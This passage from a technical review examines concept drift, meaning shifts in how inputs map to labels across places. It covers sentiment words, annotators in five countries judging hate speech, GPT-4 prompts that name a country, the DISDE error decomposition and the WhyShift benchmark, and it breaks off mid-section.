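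For r/TwoXChromosomes and r/sports, tau was 0.41, meaning the two communities put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. For r/TwoXChromosomes and r/TheRedPill, a community about "male empowerment" whose members often clash with those of r/TwoXChromosomes, it was 0.58, or about 79% of word pairs. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that communities in conflict may use sentiment words more similarly than unrelated communities do. A likely reason is that r/TwoXChromosomes and r/TheRedPill argue about the same topic, while r/sports discusses a different one. If so, topic has the same role here as product type in the invented example.

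These scores are estimates from word patterns, and nobody in the communities checked them. When Hamilton and colleagues tested SentProp on general English with a collection of about 20 million words, its ranking had a tau of only 0.28 with people's ratings of the words. Errors in either community's ranking lower the agreement between the two, even if both communities use words in exactly the same way, so the real differences are probably smaller than the low values suggest. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with different subsets of the starting words, but this does not capture errors in the word representations.

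Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, looked for words whose polarity reverses for particular products, and had people check the results. They began with a general list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words and four collections of text, about fridges, blenders, washing machines and films. Their method revises a word's polarity using the words it is joined to, since words joined by "and" usually have the same polarity and words joined by "but" usually have opposite ones. They found, for example, that "cold" is positive for a fridge and "crush" is positive for a blender, though the general list marks both as negative.

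For each collection, two people familiar with the products checked the 20 most likely reversals from each method. They confirmed 54 of the new method's 80 words, but only 15 of SentProp's 80. The comparison put SentProp at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to the task and their collections had only 10,000 to 32,000 sentences, whereas SentProp was intended for collections of about ten million words. Even so, people who know the field clearly need to check any list of reversed words from such a method.

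Wang and colleagues then measured how much the reversals reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier, which adds up the scores of the words in a sentence and adjusts for negation and intensifiers such as "very". Averaged over the four collections, it classified 61.35% of 925 labelled sentences correctly with the general word list and 79.33% with the confirmed reversals corrected. Each of these sentences contained at least one word that some method had correctly identified as reversed, so the gain over all sentences would be smaller.

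The largest gain was for films, from 56.72% to 84.91%. The film collection consisted of Twitter posts, whereas the other three contained sentences from product reviews. Words whose sentiment reversed in the film collection included "bad", as in wanting to watch something "so bad", and "insanely", as in "insanely brilliant". These uses are typical of informal writing and have little to do with films, so part of the gain probably came from the website rather than the product, which a column for the product would have hidden.

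Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on labelled text from the right domain does not need such corrections, because the labels already reflect words' polarity in that domain. This holds only for domains where labels exist. A classifier trained on labelled blender reviews could still misread "crush" in suitcase reviews.

### Adding the writer and the product

Several research groups have given a model the identity of the writer and the product along with the full text of a review. Many used the same three datasets, one of film reviews from IMDB and two of reviews from Yelp. The IMDB set has about 85,000 reviews by 1,310 writers, and the Yelp sets have about 79,000 and 231,000 reviews. The label is the writer's rating, out of ten for IMDB and out of five for Yelp, and a prediction counts as correct only if it matches that rating exactly.

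Wu and colleagues built a neural network that processes each review twice, weighting the words once according to who wrote the review and once according to the product. They also tested each pass alone and compared all three versions with a similar network that used only the text.

*Improving Document-Level Sentiment Analysis with User and Product Context* (Lyu, Foster and Graham, 2020) builds on BERT, a language model then a standard choice for classifying text. Its system keeps a running summary of each writer's and each product's earlier reviews and uses it to interpret the next one.

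| Study | Inputs | IMDB | Yelp 2013 | Yelp 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Text only | 49.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Text and product | 49.3% | 64.1% | 64.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Text and writer | 52.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Text, writer and product | 55.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Text only | 47.9% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Text, writer and product | 53.8% | 70.5% | 71.2% |

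Both studies found a gain of three to six percentage points from adding the writer and the product together. Lyu and colleagues ran each model five times, and their gains were several times larger than the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from identity alone, since a version without the running summaries already reached 52.1% on IMDB.

In the network by Wu and colleagues, information about the writer made more difference than information about the product, which alone added almost nothing. Their explanation is that the writer decides the rating. Another reason may be that the products in the IMDB data are all films. The dataset therefore lacks the distinction between films and cars that mattered for "unpredictable", and its small product effect is little evidence of how much product type would matter in a market that has both.

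The gain from both together was larger than the two separate gains combined, but some of it came from a change in training. The full version of the network was also trained to predict the rating from each of its two readings separately. Without this extra training, accuracy on IMDB was 53.8% instead of 55.0%.

These experiments show that the context still helps to predict the output once the text is known, which is one of the two conditions for drift. They do not test the other condition, that the mix of contexts differs between places, because the training and test reviews came from the same websites and largely the same people. A new country would bring writers with no earlier reviews. Lyu and colleagues examined writers and products with relatively few reviews in one of the Yelp sets. For those with less than 40% of the average number, accuracy was 63.0% with identity alone and 65.7% with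 the running summaries, but the summaries still require some earlier reviews.

A writer's identity also carries several kinds of information. A model could use it to learn that one person rates everything a star lower, that another is usually sarcastic, or that a third likes only horror films. A restaurant's identity may indicate only that its food is good. Both identities improve the prediction, and can do so without any word changing its meaning.

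Lyu and colleagues examined the 43 Yelp reviews on which their model was off by more than two stars. A few were sarcastic. More were mixed, such as one that praised the tacos and criticized the soup, and it wasn't clear which part of the visit had decided the rating. Knowing the writer may help a little, but only the writer knew what decided the rating.

### The same posts in five countries

Lee and colleagues studied hate speech, which differs from sentiment because a post can be very negative without being hateful. Their study is useful here because people in five countries judged the same posts. Since the inputs were identical, any systematic difference between the countries' labels must be a difference in the mapping from post to label.

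The researchers assembled 1,580 posts in English, 980 of them from an existing, mainly American dataset. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa, and were found by searching for terms that residents had suggested. Five people from each of these countries and five from the United States, all given the same written definition of hate speech, then judged whether every post met it. The majority vote in each country became that country's label for the post.

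All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. Agreement was lower on the 600 newly collected posts (76.2%) than on the mainly American ones (80.5%).

Two groups of five people from the same country can disagree too, so Lee and colleagues used random groups as a baseline. They ignored nationality, drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgements on each post, and compared their majority votes. Over 100,000 repetitions, the groups disagreed on about 19% of the posts on average. The average pair of countries disagreed on 21%, so most of the disagreement between two typical countries is ordinary disagreement between people.

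For some pairs, nationality mattered much more. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was seven points below the baseline, which had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between repetitions. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed more than random groups did. The baseline is a little too low, because the random groups mixed nationalities and so included some of the disagreement between countries. With ten annotators per country instead of five, the researchers could have compared groups within each country.

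Factors other than national culture may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues hired annotators through three services, one of which supplied only Americans and another only Singaporeans. Among the South Africans, 73% were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. Labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. The researchers asked annotators to consider how others of their nationality would see a post, which may have made residents of different countries look more different than they are.

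Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason for the dispute. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% and subjectivity for 37.5%. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by strong personal views on a divisive subject. Missing information was less common. It includes cases where a reader would need local knowledge, such as knowing that the EFF is a South African political party. The two researchers often disagreed before discussing the posts, so these shares are rough.

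The reasons for disagreement matter because they call for different remedies. If readers in Singapore misunderstand a South African joke, explaining it might make their labels match those of South African readers. If they understand the joke but apply a different standard of what is hateful, no missing fact about the post explains the disagreement. A model given the reader's country as an input can still learn to reproduce each country's labels, but the input then reflects a real difference in local standards, and neither set of labels is a corrected version of the other.

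Lee and colleagues also tried giving models the country as an input. They trained each of seven BERT-type language models on a single country's labels, and then on the labels of all five countries, with a tag such as "[AU]" before every post to indicate which country's label to predict. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on hateful and non-hateful posts.

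The tagged version did better in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and country and worse in the other seven. The changes ranged from a gain of 8.2 points to a loss of 4.6, and one of the 28 gains was only 0.01 points. With about 240 test posts per country, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the tag caused the improvement. A model trained on all five countries learns from five times as many labels, which alone could improve it. The researchers did not train a model on all the labels without tags, so their results can't separate the two effects. They did test a model that uses all the labels but has a separate final layer for each country, and it did better than the tagged model in 22 of the 35 combinations.

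### Context missing from a prompt

For a general-purpose language model, the input X is whatever the prompt contains, so a developer can add context by adding a sentence, without training a new classifier. A prompt containing only the word "unpredictable" doesn't indicate what is being reviewed. If the developer adds that the product is a car, the model can use what it learned about cars from other text.

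The added sentence helps only if the model has already learned how that context affects the label. The sentence supplies the value of *c* in the averaging formula, but the model still needs a good estimate of P(y|x,c). Its training data probably included many complaints about steering, but may have included far fewer examples of what people in Singapore consider hateful.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. They asked it to classify all 1,580 posts, using five wordings of the question and both orders of the two possible answers, and averaged the results. Every prompt included the definition that the human annotators had used. They then repeated the test with a country named in the prompt, for instance by asking whether the post was hate speech in Australia or telling the model to answer as a typical Australian.

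| Country whose labels count as correct | No country in the prompt | That country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.64% | 80.26% |
| United Kingdom | 79.66% | 79.66% |
| South Africa | 78.03% | 77.44% |
| Australia | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| Singapore | 74.65% | 73.27% |

Naming the country did not improve GPT-4's accuracy for any of the five countries. It changed between 6.5% and 8% of the answers, but at least as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. For Singapore, which had the most room for improvement, accuracy fell by more than a percentage point.

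GPT-4 may have had little room to improve on the American labels, since it matched the American majority about as often as one random group of five annotators matched another. Disagreement among annotators is less likely to explain its lower score for Singapore. To rule out narrow votes as a cause of error, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. On these posts, GPT-4 matched the American label 95.25% of the time and the Singaporean label 87.11% of the time.

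Among the older models in the same study, GPT-3.5 matched the labels from the United Kingdom best, and it matched Singapore's slightly better than those from the United States. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that language models judge like Americans by default.

Developers have replaced the GPT-4 of 2023 several times, so its failure to use a country's name is not evidence that a model from 2026 would fail too. The prompts were also sparse. Lee and colleagues note that background information about a country might work better than its name, but they left this for later research. A prompt could explain what a local slur means or include a few posts with the labels that people there gave them. As with any method that relies on local data, developers would need to work out how many labels are enough.

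### Does the text already contain the context?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, argue that, except in data with severe labelling noise, strong changes in P(Y|X) should be less common for text than for tabular data, because the words of a text usually contain most of the information needed to predict its label. Their experiments used only tabular data, so their claim about text is a reasonable conjecture rather than a finding.

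A reader who sees that an appliance "keeps things cold and frozen" can guess that it is a fridge and that the writer is pleased. The classifier that Wang and colleagues tested did not use this clue because it added up the scores of individual words. Some of the drift in word lists therefore comes from the classifier's crude representation of the text, as Tasche's result on dropped inputs would suggest, and a model that processes whole sentences should show less of it.

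Longer text can help, as the invented example shows. Suppose that three quarters of the "unpredictable" reviews also contain a clue, such as the word "plot" or "brakes", and that clues are equally common in film and car reviews. In B, a model that learned to use these clues in A correctly classifies 88% of the reviews with a clue and 24% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 72%. The best possible text-only model in B would reach 85%, so using A's model there lowers accuracy by 13 points, compared with 52 when no review contained a clue.

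Star ratings fit the argument less well. The models in the IMDB and Yelp studies had the text of the reviews, and telling them the writer and product still improved their scores by three to six points. Better language models may extract more from the text, but they can't extract information the writer left out. This leads to drift between countries only if their reviewers have different rating habits. If people in one country give five stars to any meal without a problem and people in another save five stars for the best meal of the year, the same polite review will come with different ratings.

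If a researcher pools all 25 annotators' judgements on a post, their disagreement looks like noise, and Liu and colleagues' exception would cover it. But some of the disagreement is between annotators from different countries, as it was with Singapore and South Africa. This part is a difference in P(Y|X) that stays hidden unless someone records the annotators' countries. The argument is safest for labels on which careful readers anywhere would agree, such as whether a text is about cars, and weaker for sarcasm and insults, where the label depends on who is reading.

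Even for hate speech, though, the average pair of countries agreed only about two points less often than random groups of annotators did. The true effect of nationality may be somewhat larger because of how the researchers built the baseline, but it is still much closer to what Liu and colleagues would expect than the 56.2% agreement among all five countries might suggest.

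## Telling a changed mapping from changed inputs

The right response to a loss of accuracy depends on what changed. If a new state only has more of the cases where the model was always unreliable, retraining on reweighted source data may be enough. If the mapping has changed, reweighting can leave the model as wrong as before, as it did in the tutoring example. Cai and colleagues built a diagnostic method to help with this choice. It requires some correct answers from the target, because a changed mapping generally can't be detected from inputs alone.

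### What unlabelled records reveal

Suppose the state with an asset test and its neighbour without one have the same mix of incomes, family sizes and rents. An agency starts using its model in the neighbouring state, where it has household records but doesn't yet know which households receive food stamps. The model's estimate for the families of four is 15 points too low, but the agency can't detect this error from the unlabelled records. The inputs have the same distribution in both states, and so do the model's predictions and confidence, because the model computes both from the inputs.

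Any test that uses only inputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in the neighbouring state, where the mapping has changed, and in a state with the same input distribution and the old mapping. If the agency sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the test will detect the real drift only 5% of the time, however many unlabelled records the agency collects.

An assumption can sometimes take the place of labels. In the flu example, 17% of all patients had a fever when 10% had flu. Suppose a clinic now sees fever in 24% of its patients. If it assumes that the fever rates among flu patients and other patients haven't changed, it can infer that 20% have flu and that a feverish patient has flu with a probability of 67%. But fever would also reach 24% if flu were no more common than before and another virus had raised the fever rate among the other patients from 10% to about 18%. The probability of flu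 given fever would then be 33%. The old probability was 47%, so the clinic can't tell from the unlabelled records alone whether to raise or lower it.

Tests on inputs also flag differences when the mapping is unchanged, and in a new state they will nearly always find some. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) addresses this by letting the user name a context that is allowed to change. The method trains a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, how likely each record is to belong to the new batch. It then randomly reassigns the records to the old and new batches many times, using these probabilities, and recalculates the difference between the batches each time. If few reassignments produce a difference as large as the real one, the context probably doesn't explain the real difference. With product type as the context, for example, the test would not flag a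 market's larger share of car reviews but could flag a change in their wording.

That procedure still tests the inputs. Cobb and Van Looveren note that it can also test for concept drift directly, by comparing outputs and treating the inputs as the context, but this requires labels from deployment, which they say are rarely available. Every context in the new batch must also occur in the old one, so an agency with records from a single state cannot use the asset test as a context.

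In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for a looser connection between observable and unobservable changes. They analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. Adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics, such as age, education and political ideology, was often not enough to carry a result from one site to another. But measured in standard deviations, the shift in those characteristics was usually larger than the shift that remained after adjusting for them. A researcher without outcomes from the target could therefore use the observed shift as a rough upper limit on the unobserved one.

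Most of these results were treatment effects, and the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random differences separate the sites, and they limit their interpretation to such settings. The model fits a state border poorly, because a legislature abolishes an asset test on purpose. In the example of the two neighbouring states, the inputs are identical, so the rough upper limit would be zero, but the actual gap for the families of four is 15 points.

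### Splitting the rise in error

Once labels arrive from the target, an error monitor can track how often the model is wrong. Suppose 20% of households are rural in the source state and 50% in the target. The model's error rate for urban households is 10% in both states, but for rural households it is 20% in the source and 50% in the target. The overall error rate is then 12% in the source and 30% in the target. A monitor of overall error would detect the rise of 18 percentage points, but it couldn't separate the effect of the larger share of rural households from the effect of worse predictions for them.

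The method of Cai and colleagues, called DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition"), splits the rise. It compares the model's errors in the two places on a mix of inputs that both places share:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

*p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the shares of source and target cases with input *x*, and ∝ means "proportional to". An input is common in the shared mix only if it is common in both places, and it is absent if either place lacks it. The formula gives 0.143 for rural households (0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7) and 0.308 for urban households (0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3). Dividing each by their sum gives a shared mix of 31.7% rural and 68.3% urban households.

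With one yes-or-no input, an analyst can simply count. With dozens of inputs, many combinations occur only once, so Cai and colleagues use a classifier:

1. Train a classifier on the inputs from both places to estimate the probability that a record comes from the target.
2. Weight each source record by the probability that it came from the target, and each target record by the probability that it came from the source. Correct the weights if one place supplied more records.
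3. Calculate the model's average loss on the source records, the weighted source records, the weighted target records and the target records, in that order.
4. Subtract each average from the next one.

The weights give both sets of records the shared mix. With equal numbers of records from each state, a rural household has a 71% probability of coming from the target, and an urban one has a 38% probability. Among 100 source records, the 20 rural ones therefore have a total weight of 14.3 and the 80 urban ones a total of 30.8, so 31.7% of the weight is rural. Among 100 target records, the 50 rural and 50 urban ones have the same two totals. The analyst should calculate the losses and weights on records that the models that produce them were not trained on, because overfitting could otherwise look like drift.

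Let *R*ₚ(*x*) and *R*_q(*x*) be the model's average loss at input *x* in the source and the target. The subtractions then give three terms:

$$E_q[R_q] - E_p[R_p] = \underbrace{E_s[R_p]-E_p[R_p]}_{\text{familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_s[R_q-R_p]}_{\text{changed mapping}} + \underbrace{E_q[R_q]-E_s[R_q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

The subscript on each *E* indicates the mix of inputs over which to average. For the households, the possible combinations are:

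| | Source mix (20% rural) | Shared mix (31.7% rural) | Target mix (50% rural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the source's error rates | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| With the target's error rates | 18.0% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

DISDE splits the rise in error from 12.0% to 30.0% into three terms. The familiar-inputs term is 1.2 points (12.0% to 13.2%), because the shared mix has more rural households than the source, and these were already harder to predict there. The mapping term is 9.5 points (13.2% to 22.7%), because the same mix of households has higher error rates in the target. The new-inputs term is 7.3 points (22.7% to 30.0%), because the target has still more rural households, which are relatively uncommon in the source.

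Cai and colleagues match each term with a remedy. Reweighting the source data may help when the familiar-inputs term is large, and collecting more of the cases that were rare in the source may help when the new-inputs term is large. When the mapping term is large, new variables or local labels may be needed. They warn that the division between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary.

The mapping term doesn't measure the gain from repairing the mapping. If the agency could restore the source's error rates, the target's error would fall from 30% to 15%, a gain of 15 points, whereas the mapping term is 9.5. The change in mix alone would have added three points to the source's error, and the change in error rates alone would have added six. The remaining nine points arise because the target has more rural households and the model is also worse at predicting each of them. DISDE divides these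 nine points between the mapping term and the input terms.

The exact division depends on the definition of the shared mix. Cai and colleagues also consider a definition that takes the smaller of *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) for each input, which would make the shared mix 28.6% rural and the mapping term 8.6 points. They repeated their census experiments with both definitions and found similar results, so the choice is unlikely to matter when one term is much larger than the others.

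The number of labels matters more. With 100 labelled target records, half of them rural, the standard error of the mapping term would be about 3.7 points, even if the agency knew the source's error rates and both mixes exactly. The 95% interval would be roughly 2 to 17 points. The same 100 labels would leave little doubt that the error had risen, so an agency may know that its model has failed long before it can tell how much of the rise came from a changed mapping.

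### West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE by deliberately omitting education from a model's inputs. They trained the model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person is employed, then evaluated it in Maryland. Education affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. They also ran two tests on age, where the training data overrepresented people up to 25 and the target was the general population.

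| Source and target | Familiar inputs | Changed mapping | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy. Between West Virginia and Maryland, the mapping term accounts for three quarters of the loss, and its standard error is only about one point. In the age tests, the researchers selected people by age, which was one of the inputs, so the mapping was the same wherever the two groups overlapped. The mapping term was close to zero, as expected. An error monitor would have shown a loss twice as large in the first age test as in Maryland, but not that the causes were different.

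The paper reports that the model in the Maryland example was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland before mentioning that education was omitted. It later identifies the 61% as the accuracy without education. The 70% almost certainly comes from the same version, because the three terms add up to 8.42 points, which fits a drop from 70% to 61% after rounding. The paper then reports a separate 70%, which is the Maryland accuracy of a new model trained in West Virginia with education among its inputs.

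This recovery of nine points helps anyone using the model in Maryland, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the drift. Education helps to predict employment in both states, so adding it could raise accuracy in Maryland without making the mapping more stable. Cai and colleagues report that the new model also did well in West Virginia, but they give no figure. A second decomposition with education included would have been a more direct check. The original 6.29 points may also include the effects of other unrecorded differences between the two states.

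### Finding where the mapping differs

A mapping term is an average, so it can hide drift. If a model's error rises by ten points for rural households and falls by ten points for urban ones, and the shared mix has equal numbers of each, the term is zero. Liu and colleagues used DISDE on their benchmark and attributed most of the large losses mainly to changed mappings. They also designed an algorithm that searches for the affected inputs without letting opposite changes cancel.

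Their algorithm starts with the classifier and weights from DISDE. It trains two new prediction models, one on the weighted source data and one on the weighted target data, so each learns the mapping for its own place on the shared mix of inputs. For every record in either dataset, it calculates the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, |*f*ₚ(*x*) − *f*_q(*x*)|. It then trains a shallow decision tree to predict this difference from the inputs, again using the weights. It outputs the part of the tree where the predicted difference exceeds a threshold the analyst chooses.

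Suppose the agency's model predicts that rural households receive food stamps and urban ones don't. Its error rates imply that 80% of rural households receive them in the source and 50% in the target, while 10% of urban households do in both. The two new models would then differ by 30 percentage points for rural households and not at all for urban ones. With a threshold of 20 points, the algorithm would return "rural". With more inputs, it returns a combination of conditions. For an income model trained in California and applied to Puerto Rico, the conditions included a college education and long working hours.

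Because the tree splits the data by simple conditions, someone who knows both places can read its output and suggest which variables might be missing. But two models trained on different samples will disagree somewhat even if the mapping is identical, and taking the absolute difference between their predictions makes all that noise look like drift. One way to check is to split the source data in half, run the algorithm on the halves as if they came from different places, and see how large a difference appears by chance.

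Liu and colleagues call their application a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis. The algorithm needs labelled target data, so it can't identify the risky households before an agency enters a new state. They also warn that collecting extra data about the groups the algorithm identifies may raise ethical and privacy concerns for marginalised people.

### Inputs that occur in only one place

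DISDE and the region-finding algorithm can compare mappings only on common support, meaning inputs that occur in both datasets. In the test where the training data contained only people up to 25, the mapping term of −0.01 therefore applies only to that age group and gives no evidence about whether the mapping changed for older people. The loss for older people was counted in the new-inputs term, and would have been even if their mapping had changed completely.

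Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that an average difference between the two mappings is undefined if the average includes inputs that one place lacks. If the source has no one over 25, its data are consistent with any chance of employment for a 40-year-old, however many records there are.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proposes comparing nearby cases instead of identical ones. The method uses optimal transport, which matches source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, with a small adjustment that makes the matching unique. It then compares the outputs of the matched cases to measure concept shift. Chen and Xia use this measure and one for covariate shift to calculate an upper limit on a model's error in the target.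 In one test, they trained a model to predict enzyme stability on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others. The estimated limits followed the actual errors closely.

A limit on the error is useful, but the new measure of concept shift can be large even when P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. Suppose the chance of receiving food stamps falls by one percentage point for every $1,000 of income in both the source state and the target state. Families in the source earn between $20,000 and $30,000, and each is matched with a target family that earns $10,000 more. The matched families' chances differ by ten points, so the measure is 0.10 even though the rule is the same. Matching avoids an undefined quantity by counting differences between neighbouring inputs as part of the concept shift.

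Random outcomes also distort the estimate, because it compares one household's label with another's. If two families both have a 50% chance of receiving food stamps, their labels will differ half the time, so the estimated shift is 0.5 when the true shift is zero. If the target family's chance is instead 65%, the labels still differ half the time, and the estimate is still 0.5 when the true shift is 0.15. For the families of four, the estimate would be the same with or without drift. Chen and Xia prove that this upward bias disappears when the inputs fully determine the output and is limited when outputs are fairly predictable. The estimate is therefore better suited to tasks like recognizing objects in pictures than to predicting who receives a benefit.

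### Missing context or a different rule

Even within common support, a large mapping term can have different causes. In the third state of the savings example, 40% of the families of four received food stamps instead of 50%, because more of them were above the savings limit. A fourth state could have the same share of families above the limit as the first, but with only 47.5% of families below it receiving food stamps instead of 60%. Its overall rate would also be 0.8 × 47.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 40%. If the recorded inputs have the same distribution, nobody can tell the third state from the fourth without data on savings. The missing variable explains the whole difference between the first and third states, but families in the fourth get different results than families with the same savings in the first.

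Recording savings and repeating the decomposition would separate these two cases. Cai and colleagues allow the decomposition to include variables that the model doesn't receive, so the analyst can test a candidate variable without retraining the model. Retraining would change the model's errors for other reasons.

Suppose the agency suspects that farmland explains the errors among rural households. In the source state, 20% of rural households own farmland, compared with 80% in the target. If the suspicion is right, the model might be wrong about 10% of rural households without farmland and 60% of those with it, in both states. This would produce the overall rural error rates of 20% in the source and 50% in the target. If the suspicion is wrong, each state's overall rate applies whether or not a household owns farmland. The table gives the terms in percentage points.

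| Variables in the decomposition | Familiar inputs | Changed mapping | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural or urban | 1.2 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Farmland added, and it explains the errors | 2.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Farmland added, and it is irrelevant | 0.4 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

If farmland explains the errors, the mapping term falls to zero. The total loss stays at 18 points because the agency has not yet changed the model. But the mapping term also falls, from 9.5 to 7.2, if farmland is irrelevant, because rural households in the two states look less alike once the records include farmland and so make up a smaller part of the shared mix. A modest fall in the mapping term is therefore poor evidence that the added variable matters, especially if the new-inputs term also rises.

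A fall to zero is much better evidence, but it isn't proof. Farmland could be a proxy for something else, such as the distance to the nearest benefits office. The agency might then get good predictions in this target state and bad ones in the next, where farms are closer to town. Liu and colleagues are similarly careful about English proficiency, the variable they added to the income model. They say it "may be one cause" of the drift in Puerto Rico, and adding it brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

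Removing information can have the opposite effect and turn a change in inputs into a change in mapping. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards with a different mix of regions. They applied DISDE to the features that each network computes from an image. Performance fell by about seven points in total for both networks, but the mapping term was −0.04 points for the network with ordinary training and 5.29 points for the one trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart. The second network probably discarded clues to time and place that it needed to interpret the images.

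This procedure cannot check the asset test itself as a possible omitted variable when it compares only two states, one with the test and one without. A column for the law would let the classifier tell the states apart perfectly, leaving the shared mix empty and the mapping term undefined. It can check savings and farmland because both states have households with and without them.

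## How often and how badly models fail in another state, city or hospital

To measure how often a changed mapping explains a model's failure in a new place, Liu and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark from five tabular datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a young adult has moved house in the past year, and whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a road accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes.

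The researchers trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They describe seven settings in detail, each with one source and one target. For each setting, they took the best configuration of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. They then broke down its loss of accuracy using DISDE, which compares errors on a mix of inputs that both places share.

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed mapping |
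|---|---|---|---|
| Accident delay | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010 to New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

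Liu and colleagues picked these pairs to cover a wide range of shares, so the table can't show how common each kind of failure is. The age setting is artificial, with people up to about 25 making up 80% of the source records and 20% of the target records. Selecting people by age leaves the mapping unchanged, as in the age tests by Cai and colleagues, so the 0% is a check on the method. The taxi loss is the least certain figure. XGBoost lost an average of 13.5 points between New York and Bogotá over ten runs, while the other six averages are within about a point of the losses in the table.

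A ten-point drop in accuracy can also understate a failure. In the survey data, 41% of Californian workers earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. XGBoost trained in California classified 71.7% of Puerto Rican workers correctly, but predicting that none of them earned more than $50,000 would have been right about 89% of the time. This outcome is easier to predict in Puerto Rico, so comparing the model's accuracy there with its accuracy in California hides most of the failure.

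### Places and demographic groups

Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the model with the best one available for the target:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\text{target error of the model trained on the source}}{\text{lowest target error of any model of that type}} - 1$$

If the source's model is wrong on about 12% of the target's cases and the best model is wrong on about 10%, the regret is 20%. For California and Puerto Rico, the regret is at least about 165%. The Californian model was wrong on 28.3% of Puerto Rico's cases, while giving the same answer for every case would be wrong on only about 10.6%, so the best model's error is no higher than that.

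They calculated the same measure for demographic groups in five datasets that researchers often use for such comparisons. For each dataset, they trained a model on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, an older set of census records, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The regret was small in all five. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had reached a compatible result in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), where methods based on decision trees performed well across groups in eight datasets.

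A likely reason is that groups in the same dataset share many context variables, such as laws, prices and how an office keeps its records. The mix of groups also explains little of the Puerto Rican failure, since it is similar in both places. White men make up 33% of the Californian records and 35% of the Puerto Rican ones, while non-white women make up 18% and 15%.

Low regret between groups doesn't mean that a model is equally accurate for both, or fair to them. If the best possible model is wrong about 10% of one group and 30% of the other, a model that matches it has no regret in either. Low regret also isn't evidence that a model will work in other places. Researchers use COMPAS, one of the five datasets, to predict reoffending, but its criminal records all come from one county in Florida. A model that works for several groups there might still fail in a county where police make arrests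 for different reasons. A court considering a risk model from elsewhere would still need a test on local cases, even if the model had low regret on COMPAS.

### How common a changed mapping is

The WhyShift paper gives two different figures for its main result. Its introduction attributes most of the loss to changed mappings in 80% of 169 pairs of places, while a later section gives 87.2%. Both passages describe the 169 as pairs in which the model lost more than eight points.

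According to an appendix, 169 counts all pairs in the six natural settings: 50 targets for each of the three survey tasks between states, 13 for accidents, three for taxis and three for later years. The 87.2% is a share of only the pairs that lost more than eight points. It can't be a share of all 169, because 147 pairs would make 87.0% and 148 would make 87.6%. The mapping accounted for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the pairs that lost more than eight points, according to the paper. The smallest number of pairs that gives both percentages is 47, with 41 pairs making 87.2% and 33 making 70.2%.

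The 80% probably comes from a different count, which covers all 22 settings in the full benchmark. For each setting, the paper lists how many pairs lost more than five points. These add up to 350 pairs, and the mapping was responsible for most of the loss in 280 of them, or exactly 80%. But one row must be wrong, since it lists 31 such pairs for an accident model that the researchers tested in 13 states. Without that row, the share is 85%, so the discrepancy affects the sample size more than the conclusion.

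The same list shows how often models lost a lot of accuracy. The table below omits the faulty row and the two artificial age settings.

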